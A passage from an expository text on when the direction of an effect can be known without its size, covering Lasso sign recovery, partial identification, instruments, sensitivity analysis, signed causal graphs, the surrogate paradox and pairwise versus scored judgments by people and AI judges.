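The Lasso can get every sign right and still make the nonzero coefficients too small, as it does with both of them in the second row of the table. Wainwright shows that this shrinkage makes the Lasso's estimates less accurate than those of someone who knew the relevant variables in advance. A researcher who trusts the selection can fix this by running ordinary least squares on the selected variables alone.

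Conversely, *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the Lasso's estimates can converge to the true coefficients even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the first row of the table, for example, all three errors shrink to zero along with λ, but x₃ still has the wrong sign. A recent review, *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026), accordingly lists separate requirements, a *compatibility condition* for accurate estimates and the irrepresentable condition for finding the right variables.

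The earlier finding that learning the sign of a single effect usually takes less data than estimating its size still holds for coefficients well away from zero. This result differs because most of the coefficients here are exactly zero, and an estimate of 0.001 for one of them counts as a sign error even though it is close to the true value.

The best penalty for prediction is also generally the wrong one for recovering signs. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) considers a very easy case in which one variable predicts the outcome and all the others are independent noise. As the data and the number of variables grow, the penalty that gives the best predictions selects the wrong set of variables with probability approaching one. The best predictions come from a light penalty that lets in some noise variables, because a heavy penalty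 shrinks the real coefficient, and that hurts prediction much more than a few noise variables with tiny coefficients do.

A larger penalty does recover the right variables. But researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, where they fit the model on part of the data and keep the penalty whose fitted model best predicts the rest. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves that this procedure, too, does not reliably find the right variables.

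### Dropping the small coefficients

One remedy is to fit the Lasso with a light penalty and then set every small coefficient to zero. In the first row of the table, any cutoff between 0.15 and 1.85 would remove x₃ and keep the two real causes.

Tardivel and Bogdan (2018), in *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, find the exact condition under which this *thresholded Lasso* can work when there are at least as many variables as observations. The true coefficients β must have a smaller sum of absolute values than any other coefficients that would give the same noiseless outcomes:

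if Xγ = Xβ and γ ≠ β, then Σ|γⱼ| > Σ|βⱼ|.

Here X is the data table, with a row for each observation and a column for each variable. This condition is weaker than the irrepresentable condition. Some cutoff correctly separates the positive, zero and negative coefficients if the condition holds and the nonzero coefficients are large enough, but no cutoff does if the condition fails.

In an example with 100 observations of 300 independent variables, the ordinary Lasso could recover the signs with at most 10 relevant variables, and the thresholded version with up to 25. With 20 relevant variables, the ordinary Lasso almost never succeeded, while the thresholded version's success rate approached 95% as the effects grew. Tardivel and Bogdan were surprised that giving every pair of variables a correlation of 0.9 hardly changed how often the weaker condition held.

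They chose the cutoff by adding columns of pure noise to the data and measuring how large those columns' coefficients became. The method therefore estimates sizes first and uses them to determine signs, and the initial fit works best with a penalty chosen to make the size estimates accurate.

The *adaptive Lasso* is another way around the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu attribute the Lasso's failures to shrinking the real coefficients too much, which irrelevant variables then make up for. The adaptive Lasso reduces this shrinkage by fitting twice and penalizing a variable less the second time if its first estimate was large. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) notes that this removes the need for the condition, but uses the ordinary Lasso because a second stage takes more computation.

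*2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the variables before fitting. In an example where the total is 1.125, the right amount of noise lets the Lasso recover exactly the right variables. It may also be unnecessary to get every sign right. According to *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026), if only a small fraction of variables violate the condition, the sign of a typical coefficient can still be correct with high probability.

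### Right signs with equal weights

All of this work tries to find unknown signs. When people already know the signs, they may hardly need the sizes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of variables. The simplest was to put the variables on a common scale, give each the sign that common sense suggests, and add them up with equal weights. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

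| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades (90 students, 10 variables) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time, and beat weights fitted by regression in the two smaller data sets. Even random weights with the right signs did better than the judges. Regression clearly did better than equal weights only with the 861 patients, which fits Dawes's rule of thumb that it needs 15 to 20 observations per variable to do so.

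Equal weights work well because changing the weights moderately hardly changes the predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Suppose the best index is 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The equal-weight index X + Y has a correlation of 0.95 with it. If X and Y are normally distributed, the two indexes rank two randomly chosen options in the same order 90% of the time. With the wrong sign on Y, the index becomes X − Y, the correlation falls to 0.32, and the rankings match only 60% of the time. Equal weights do even better when the variables are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are.

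Equal weighting depends on someone having already chosen the right variables. If 10 of 1,000 uncorrelated candidates matter equally, an equal-weight index of all 1,000 has a correlation of only 0.1 with the best index, even with the right signs on those 10. Dawes thought that people were good at choosing variables and knowing their directions, but bad at combining them. The Lasso is for cases where people can't choose the variables themselves.

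Equal weights also work when nobody can measure the objective, so weights can't be fitted to it. Dawes describes a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each should count. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each criterion, then weighted the criteria equally. The resulting bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. Knowing only the direction of each criterion had narrowed the choice to eight bullets, because each of the others was worse than one of the eight on at least one criterion and better than it on none. Choosing among the eight still required some set of weights.

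### When the sign depends on the other variables

Chatterjee and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called *uniLasso*. It first regresses the outcome on each variable alone, then runs a form of Lasso in which each coefficient must either keep its one-variable sign or be zero. In the cancer data, the ordinary Lasso selected 12 biomarkers and reversed the signs of two. One of these had a coefficient of −0.34 on its own and +6.25 alongside the others. UniLasso selected 9 biomarkers, reversed no signs, and made 3 errors on new patients, compared with 4 for the Lasso.

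They also tested a version that uses the signs from the one-variable regressions but not the sizes. In simulations with 300 observations of 1,000 variables, its prediction error was almost the same (0.60 instead of 0.59), but it kept 40 variables instead of 15. The sizes were therefore useful mainly for deciding which variables to leave out. The ordinary Lasso predicted slightly better than either version, with an error of 0.55, but kept 54 variables.

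Sometimes the one-variable sign is wrong. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and the true coefficients are 1 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. Regressing the outcome on x₂ alone gives a slope of +0.2, because high values of x₂ tend to come with high values of x₁. UniLasso would never give x₂ its correct negative sign. In a similar simulation with a coefficient of −0.5, where the one-variable slope is zero, uniLasso's prediction error was about twice the Lasso's.

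But for someone deciding whether to raise x₂, the correct sign depends on whether doing so also changes x₁. If x₁ stays fixed, raising x₂ by one unit changes the outcome by −0.3. If raising x₂ by one unit also causes x₁ to rise by half a unit, the outcome changes by 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. When the variables are normally distributed, both cases produce data with exactly the same distribution.

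## Finding the direction of a causal effect when its size cannot be pinned down

Raising x₂ in the last example could change the outcome by −0.3 or by +0.2, and a researcher with unlimited data still couldn't tell which. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes identification problems like this one, which remain however large the sample, from statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows. An identification problem often leaves a range of possible effects, and a researcher can determine the sign only if the whole range lies on one side of zero.

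### What the data show without assumptions

Suppose the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), and a fraction p of people get some treatment. Nobody sees how treated people would have done without it, or how untreated people would have done with it. If everyone were treated, the share of good outcomes could lie anywhere in an interval of width 1 − p, because we don't know how the untreated would have done. If nobody were treated, the share could lie anywhere in an interval of width p. The average effect is the difference between these shares, so its range has width (1 − p) + p = 1.

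Manski and Daniel Nagin studied 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah. Courts sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 23% of those did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the others. If everyone had received residential treatment, the share who did not reoffend would have been between 0.11 × 0.23 = 0.025 and 0.025 + 0.89 = 0.915. If nobody had, it would have been between 0.89 × 0.41 = 0.365 and 0.365 + 0.11 = 0.475. The average effect is therefore between 0.025 − 0.475 = −0.45 and 0.915 − 0.365 = +0.55.

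Before seeing any data, a researcher knows only that the effect is between −1 and +1. The data narrow that range to an interval of width 1, but every such interval between −1 and +1 contains zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that data alone can rule out some sizes of the effect but cannot determine its sign.

The obvious estimate for Utah is 23% − 41% = −18 percentage points. It is correct if the courts' choices were unrelated to how the offenders would have fared, but Manski shows that this assumption can give the wrong sign. Suppose tutoring adds 5 points to every pupil's test score, and a school tutors only those who would score below 50 even with it. If no pupil would score between 45 and 50 without tutoring, every tutored pupil scores below 50 and every other pupil scores at least 50. Comparing the two groups then makes tutoring look harmful, even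 though it would raise every pupil's score.

The error can also go the other way. The action described earlier gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. If people can foresee their own result, only those who would gain will take it. They gain 1 and everyone else gets 0, so comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of +1, but the average effect on the whole population would be −9.01. Manski adds that no data could change the mind of a researcher who is convinced that people's choices were unrelated to their outcomes.

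*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes other assumptions that narrow the range. One is that whoever chose the treatments chose the better one for each person. If the Utah courts did so, residential treatment for everyone would have had an effect between −0.365 and +0.025, so it could have helped only slightly but might have done a lot of harm. Another is that treatment never harms anyone. Making that assumption raises the lower end of the range to zero, but it also settles in advance most of the question of whether the treatment helps or harms.

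### What an instrument adds

An *instrument* influences who gets a treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A common example is random assignment in a trial where some patients don't follow their assignment. Here Z = 1 for patients assigned to a drug and Z = 0 for the rest. *Compliers* take the drug if assigned to it and not otherwise. *Always-takers* take it whatever their assignment, *never-takers* refuse it whatever their assignment, and *defiers* do the opposite of what they were assigned.

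Machado, Shaikh and Vytlacil (2019), in *Instrumental variables and the sign of the average treatment effect*, ask when such a trial can determine the sign of the drug's average effect on all patients. They consider two monotonicity assumptions, one about treatment and one about outcomes. The first is that assignment never leads one patient to take the drug and another to avoid it, which rules out defiers if assignment raises use of the drug overall. The second is that the drug never helps one patient and harms another. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance whether the drug only helps or only harms.

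Let d be the rate of good outcomes when Z = 1 minus the rate when Z = 0. Under both assumptions, the drug's average effect on all patients has the same sign as d. Without defiers, assignment changes only whether compliers take the drug, so d is the average effect on compliers multiplied by their share of patients. If d is positive, the drug must have helped some compliers. The outcome-side assumption then implies that it harms nobody, so its average effect on all patients is also positive.

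With only the treatment-side assumption, the drug might help compliers and harm the others. The average effect is certain to be positive only if d exceeds

P(untreated, good outcome | Z = 1) + P(treated, bad outcome | Z = 0).

The first term counts never-takers who did well and might have done badly on the drug. The second counts always-takers who did badly and might have done well without it. Their sum is the most harm that could exist without showing up in the data.

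Suppose a trial gives these results, as shares of each assigned group:

| Group | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0, all untreated | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Z = 1, treated | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Z = 1, untreated | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Nobody takes the drug when Z = 0, so there are no always-takers or defiers, and the treatment-side assumption holds automatically. The difference d is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which exceeds the threshold of 0.10 + 0 = 0.10, so the average effect is positive.

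We can bound the average effect by adding up the contributions of the different types of patient, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) does. Compliers are 60% of patients and contribute 0.25. Never-takers are the other 40%, and we never observe how they respond to the drug. Never-takers who did well without it are 0.10 of all patients, and at worst the drug would make them all do badly. Those who did badly are 0.30 of all patients, and at best it would make them all do well. The average effect is therefore between 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. The upper end is almost four times the lower end, but both are positive. Adding the outcome-side assumption only raises the lower end to 0.25.

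Now suppose the drug works less well for compliers, so that only 0.23 of the Z = 1 group are treated and have a good outcome, while 0.37 are treated and have a bad one. Then d is 0.08, below the threshold, and the range is −0.02 to 0.38. The outcome-side assumption would show that the effect is positive, since it implies a range of 0.08 to 0.38.

Finding the sign also takes more data when d must exceed a positive threshold. In the first version of the trial, d is 0.25 but only 0.15 above the threshold, so reaching the same confidence takes about 2.7 times as many patients. A larger share of compliers makes the sign easier to determine because it leaves fewer patients whose response is unknown.

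Researchers can partly check the assumptions behind an instrument. If 30% of the Z = 1 group went untreated and had good outcomes, but only 25% of the entirely untreated Z = 0 group did well, then never-takers alone would account for more good outcomes than everyone together. Apart from sampling error, that is impossible if assignment was random and affected outcomes only through the drug. The outcome-side assumption is harder to check. Machado and colleagues prove that any data consistent with a valid instrument and no defiers are also consistent with those two conditions and the outcome-side assumption together. The assumption is also strong, because it requires that, apart from patients it doesn't affect, the drug helps or harms in the strictest of the three senses given at the start.

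If there may be defiers, a positive d can even be a sign that a treatment is harmful. For example, an invitation might lead many people who would be harmed by a treatment to read about it and stay away. The invited group would then do better because fewer of its members take the treatment.

All of this concerns the effect of giving the drug to everyone. If the decision is only whether to *offer* it to similar patients, the relevant effect is that of the offer, which is d. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the sign and size of d without either monotonicity assumption.

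### Regressions that reverse everyone's sign

Many instruments are valid only after the researcher accounts for other characteristics. For example, growing up near a college makes people more likely to attend one, but families near colleges differ from other families. The usual regression adjusts for these differences but assumes that growing up near a college changes attendance by the same amount in every group.

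*When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (Słoczyński, 2020) shows that a linear IV estimate can be negative even when the treatment helps everyone. This can happen when the instrument encourages treatment in some groups and discourages it in others, because the estimate is then a weighted average of the groups' effects in which some weights are negative.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the instrument is switched on for half the members of each. In group A, the instrument raises the share treated by 0.6, and treatment has an effect of +1. In group B, the instrument lowers the share treated by 0.2, and treatment has an effect of +5. On average, the instrument changes the outcome by (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 5)/2 = −0.2 and the share treated by (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = +0.2. The regression divides the first number by the second, which gives −1. This is the same as weighting group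 A's effect by 1.5 and group B's by −0.5.

Słoczyński recommends first checking whether the instrument shifts treatment in the same direction in every group. If it doesn't, the researcher can relabel its values so that 1 always means encouragement. In the example, the estimate becomes (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 5)/(0.6 + 0.2) = +2, the average effect on people whose treatment the instrument changes.

In real data on college and earnings, negative weights distorted the size of the estimate but not its sign. The usual regression implied that attending college raises earnings by 60 log points, or about 82%. The corrected estimates were roughly 20%.

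### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Without an instrument, researchers usually adjust for the differences they can measure, but unmeasured differences may still bias the result. *Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the conclusion. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says the method's first use, in the 1950s debate over smoking, was arguably its most successful.

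In a study by Hammond and Horn, smokers' risk of lung cancer was 10.73 times that of nonsmokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009) that a hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly associated with cancer as smoking was, and that nobody had found or suggested one.

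A little algebra shows why the gene would also have to be much more common among smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless, a fraction a of smokers and a smaller fraction b of nonsmokers carry the gene, and the risk of cancer is r with the gene and s without it. Smokers' risk divided by nonsmokers' risk is then

(ar + (1 − a)s) / (br + (1 − b)s),

which is never more than a/b when r is at least s. To produce a ratio of 10.73, the gene must be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers.

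Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove a stronger result that covers any number of hidden causes of any kind. If a hidden cause is at most K times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk by at most R, it can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

KR/(K + R − 1).

The gene example reaches this limit when every smoker carries the gene and one in K nonsmokers does. If K and R are both 10.73, the limit is 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 10.73/5.63 = 1.91. If K and R are equal, both would have to be at least 20.95 for a hidden cause to explain the whole association. According to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), VanderWeele and Ding proposed this number as a standard measure in 2017 and called it the *E-value*. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,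 the E-value is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

Ding and VanderWeele also give a formula for reducing an effect to any chosen size. The table uses this formula to compare how large K and R must be, when they are equal, to halve the excess risk and to remove it entirely.

| Observed risk ratio | K and R needed to halve the excess risk | K and R needed to remove it (E-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
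| 1.5 | 1.69 | 2.37 |
| 2.5 | 2.21 | 4.44 |
| 10.73 | 3.06 | 20.95 |

For a large effect, the sign is much more secure than the size. A hidden cause with K and R of about 3 could account for half of smokers' excess risk, but both would have to be about seven times as large to account for all of it. If the reported increase in risk is only 10% (a risk ratio of 1.1), a weak hidden cause could account for all of it, and a slightly stronger one could mean that the true effect is in the opposite direction. Epidemiologists have to take this possibility seriously whenever they report an increase that small.

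An error in an estimated effect changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the cutoff for acting. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a model that predicts who will buy something can therefore be better at identifying the people an advertisement will influence than a model that estimates the advertisement's effect directly.

An E-value measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association, but not how likely such a cause is to exist. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes turning such thresholds into probabilities. *The impossible confounder* does something similar for a COVID-19 vaccine whose recipients had 0.08 times the risk of others. It puts the probability that a hidden cause could explain this difference at 3.9%, even allowing for one that is 20 times as common among the vaccinated and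 cuts the risk by 99.9%. But that figure depends on how likely the analyst thinks strong hidden causes are, which can't be determined from the data. These calculations also don't protect against measurement error or a badly chosen sample.

### Multiplying signs along a causal graph

Sometimes people know the direction of each step in a causal process but not its size. In *Fundamental Concepts of Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Wellman worked out how to combine such knowledge. He drew an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and marked it + or −. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows. If a drug lowers blood pressure (−) and higher blood pressure makes strokes more likely (+), the drug makes strokes less likely by that path, because − times + is −.

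When several paths connect an action to an outcome, their signs determine the direction of the overall effect only if they agree. Aspirin makes clots less likely (−), and clots cause strokes (+), so this path is negative. But aspirin also makes bleeding more likely (+), and bleeding in the brain causes strokes (+), so this second path is positive. In Wellman's system the combined sign is "?", and learning more about the signs of the individual effects doesn't resolve it. To decide whether aspirin prevents more strokes than it causes in a given patient, a doctor has to compare the sizes of the two effects.

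This is a serious limitation in large graphs. If each of five paths is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance that they all have the same sign is about 6%. A "?" also spreads to everything further along the graph, unless another part of the path has no effect.

A positive arrow also has to mean more than "raises on average". Suppose a patient needs at least 3 units of a hormone to recover. Without treatment, every patient has 4 units. Treatment leaves half of them with 0 and half with 10, which raises the average to 5. More of the hormone never makes recovery less likely, so the arrows from treatment to hormone and from hormone to recovery both look positive, but treatment cuts the recovery rate from 100% to 50%.

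Wellman's definition rules this out because it allows a positive arrow only when the stochastic dominance described earlier holds for all values of the effect's other direct causes. The hormone treatment does not meet this condition because it makes levels above 3 less likely. Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins use a similar condition in *Signed Directed Acyclic Graphs for Causal Inference* (2010) and prove when the signs of paths determine the sign of a causal effect.

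In 2008, VanderWeele, Robins and Miguel Hernán showed how the signs of the arrows in a signed graph can also reveal the direction of the bias from a hidden cause. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. If severity is the only hidden cause and its arrows meet the condition, the bias makes the drug look more harmful than it is. So if treated patients still die less often than untreated ones, the drug must be helping, even though nobody measured how sick the patients were. If treated patients die more often, the drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to patients who were already more likely to die.

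### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers often measure a marker, such as blood pressure, as a proxy for survival because waiting to count deaths takes too long. Their reasoning follows a signed path with two arrows: the treatment improves the marker, and a better marker goes with longer survival. In *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (2007), Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia gave the name *surrogate paradox* to cases where both statements are true but the treatment makes the final outcome worse.

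The best-known example involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and by the late 1980s many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent sudden death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduces deaths after a heart attack. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried one or more drugs. Researchers then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if the drug had already reduced their extra beats by at least 80%, so everyone in the comparison had shown a large improvement in this marker on the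 treatment.

Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average follow-up of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The difference between the death rates is four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, because of the deaths.

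VanderWeele's *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) describes three ways such a reversal can happen. In one, the treatment affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the marker. This seems to have happened in CAST, since drugs of this type can themselves trigger fatal arrhythmias. Adding that path to the graph would have changed the predicted sign from "helps" to "?".

The marker and the outcome may also share a cause. A badly scarred heart may both produce extra beats and be more likely to fail, and suppressing the beats does not repair the scar. The marker would still predict death accurately in untreated patients, but improving it would save nobody, and even a small direct harm from the drug would make its total effect negative.

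Finally, the treatment may improve the marker on average but reduce survival, even if a better marker never shortens anyone's life. Suppose the treatment improves the marker in 90 patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, and worsens it in 10 patients whose survival does. The treatment then affects survival only in those 10 patients, and it harms them.

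## Asking people or models which option is better

Many objectives have no outcome, like survival, that can be counted. Whether an answer helped the person who asked for it is a matter of judgment, so AI developers ask people or, increasingly, other AI models to judge. They can ask which of two options is better, which gives the sign of the difference between them. They can ask for a thumbs up or down on a single option, which gives the sign of the difference between that option and whatever standard the judge has in mind. Or they can ask for a score, which estimates how good the option is.

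### What comparisons reveal about size

Comparing the same two options many times can show something about how much better one is, as well as which is better, because judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers more often when the options are close.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of this in 1927. In its simplest form, every option has a quality, and a judge perceives the difference between two qualities plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. If a and b are the qualities of A and B, then

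P(judge prefers A to B) = Φ((a − b)/σ).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, from 1952, uses a similar curve that is easier to compute:

P(judge prefers A to B) = S(a − b), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each gap in score is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. The gap between A and C is 2.2, so judges should prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. Thurstone's model gives gaps of 0.67σ and predicts 91%.

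RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which developers fit a reward model by minimizing −log S(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer). The reward model's scores therefore differ by particular amounts, even though people said only which answer they preferred.

The only unit for these sizes is the noise in the judges' answers. If every judge prefers A, the best-fitting gap between A and B is infinite. Nearly everyone would rather have $10 than nothing, and $1,000 than nothing, so those two comparisons can't show that one gain is a hundred times the other. Both models also give the same result for one judge who is 75% sure A is better as for a crowd in which 75% firmly prefer A and 25% firmly prefer B, which is one reason comparisons alone can't settle trade-offs between people.

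Comparisons show which option is better, but not whether it helps. Adding 5 to every option's quality score leaves the probability of each preference unchanged, and judges may reliably prefer A to B when both are worse than doing nothing. The options must include the baseline action, in this case doing nothing, to show whether A helps.

### Thumbs up or down

A judge who gives a thumbs up or down is comparing the answer to an unstated baseline. Someone used to bad assistants may give a thumbs up to an answer that would disappoint someone used to good ones.

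Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains a language model on such verdicts and has to supply the baseline itself. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would give. Training tries to increase

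- S(β(r − z₀)) for answers with a thumbs up, and
- S(β(z₀ − r)) for answers with a thumbs down,

where β sets how quickly the curve levels off. This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with the model's own average answer as the opponent.

To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues took pairs of compared answers and gave the preferred answer in each pair a thumbs up and the other a thumbs down. With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that uses the comparisons directly. On a test of mathematical reasoning, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair, and 49.5% when KTO was run without the reference point.

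Ignoring which answers were paired evidently did little harm here. But the experiment doesn't show that a thumbs up contains as much information as a comparison, because KTO also uses a different training formula. Answers with an extreme r have almost no influence on training, which protects the model from mislabeled examples but may also keep it from learning from difficult ones. The labels were also artificial, since the better of two bad answers still got a thumbs up, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call a naive assumption.

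### Comparing or scoring

A judge who says only which option is better may leave out useful information. Suppose, as in Thurstone's model, that the judge's impression of the difference has noise σ. The table shows what is lost when the judge reports only the sign of this impression instead of the impression itself.

| True difference | Chance that one comparison is right | Comparisons for a 95% chance of a correct majority | Comparisons that reveal as much about size as one full report |
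|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 54% | about 420 | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 84% | 5 | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 98% | 1 | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 1 | 69 |

When one option is much better than the other, nearly every comparison favors it, so it is easy to tell which is better but hard to tell by how much. When the options are close, recording only which one is judged better in each comparison loses surprisingly little information about the size of the difference.

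The table assumes that people form the same impression whichever question they get. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that they don't. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers and randomly assigned each worker to compare or to score. They then checked how often the scores put two items in the wrong order. Five of the tasks had right answers:

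| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing two items was faster and more accurate every time than scoring each one. It was faster partly because one answer covered two items, but that doesn't explain why it was more accurate. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher.

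Comparisons sometimes also gave better estimates of size. Using answers from five workers at a time, Shah and colleagues estimated the actual distances, pitches and numbers of mistakes. The average squared error for distances was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from scores. Comparisons did slightly better for pitch and about the same for spelling. However, Shah and colleagues first rescaled both sets of estimates so that the largest and smallest values matched the true ones, which gave the comparisons the unit and zero point that they lack.

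*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a fuller version of this analysis, describes another weakness of scores. Some judges are generous and others strict, and a judge's standards may drift. These differences matter less when the same judge sees both options.

Shah and colleagues also prove how the error from scoring and from comparing depends on noise. With d items and n judgments spread evenly, the best estimate from scores with noise σ_c has an average squared error of dσ_c²/n. For comparisons with noise σ_o, the error is dσ_o²/n times a factor that depends on how large the differences between items are relative to the noise. So collecting more judgments or adding more items doesn't change which method is more accurate. The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy comparisons must be to be more accurate than scores, because its upper limit on the factor is at least 400,000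 times its lower limit. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both scoring and comparing on a few questions with known answers.

Ratings and comparisons can also be used together. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option whose quality is estimated from the data. This puts both on one scale, with the imaginary option as the boundary between favorable and unfavorable.

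In one study's simulations with 100 options, equal costs and randomly chosen questions, ratings, comparisons and an even mixture of the two did about equally well. The researchers then looked for a realistic setting where mixing would do better, and used one where comparisons cost more than ratings, the best options matter most, a few options are far better than the rest, and early ratings determine which options to compare. In the most striking case, where a comparison cost as much as eight thumbs-up-or-down ratings, either method alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true qualities, while the mixture reached over 0.9. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget did about as well as the mixture.

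The reason is in the last two rows of the table. The best options get a thumbs up almost every time, so ratings can't separate them, but ratings can show with little effort which options are worth comparing. The size of the gain is less convincing, because the budget was large enough to rate every option a thousand times.

### Conflicting results on AI judges

Studies of AI judges disagree about whether comparisons or scores are more reliable.

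Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, favor scoring answers separately over comparing them directly. They used two Llama models (3.2 3B and 3.3 70B) and two Qwen2.5 models (3B and 72B) as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The rewrites flipped about 35% of the comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewrites flipped only 9% of the preferences implied by the scores.

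A judge can have a low flip rate without being accurate. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues also measured accuracy, using cases where a program could check which answer followed the formatting instructions. When they made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate as before.

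Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found in *MENLO* that models agreed with people more often about which of two answers was better when they scored both side by side. The data contain 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, with human ratings from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone and local knowledge. They tested eight models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, two Qwen3 models and three Llama models. When a judge scored one answer at a time, its scores matched the human ratings on which answer was better, or whether they tied, for 37% to 45% of pairs. When it scored both answers together, agreement rose to between 50% and 59%.

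However, these judges never had to say which answer was better, because they scored each answer and could give both the same score. The study therefore shows that seeing two options together helps, but not that asking which option is better is more effective than asking how much better it is.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that task. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither answer scored significantly higher overall.

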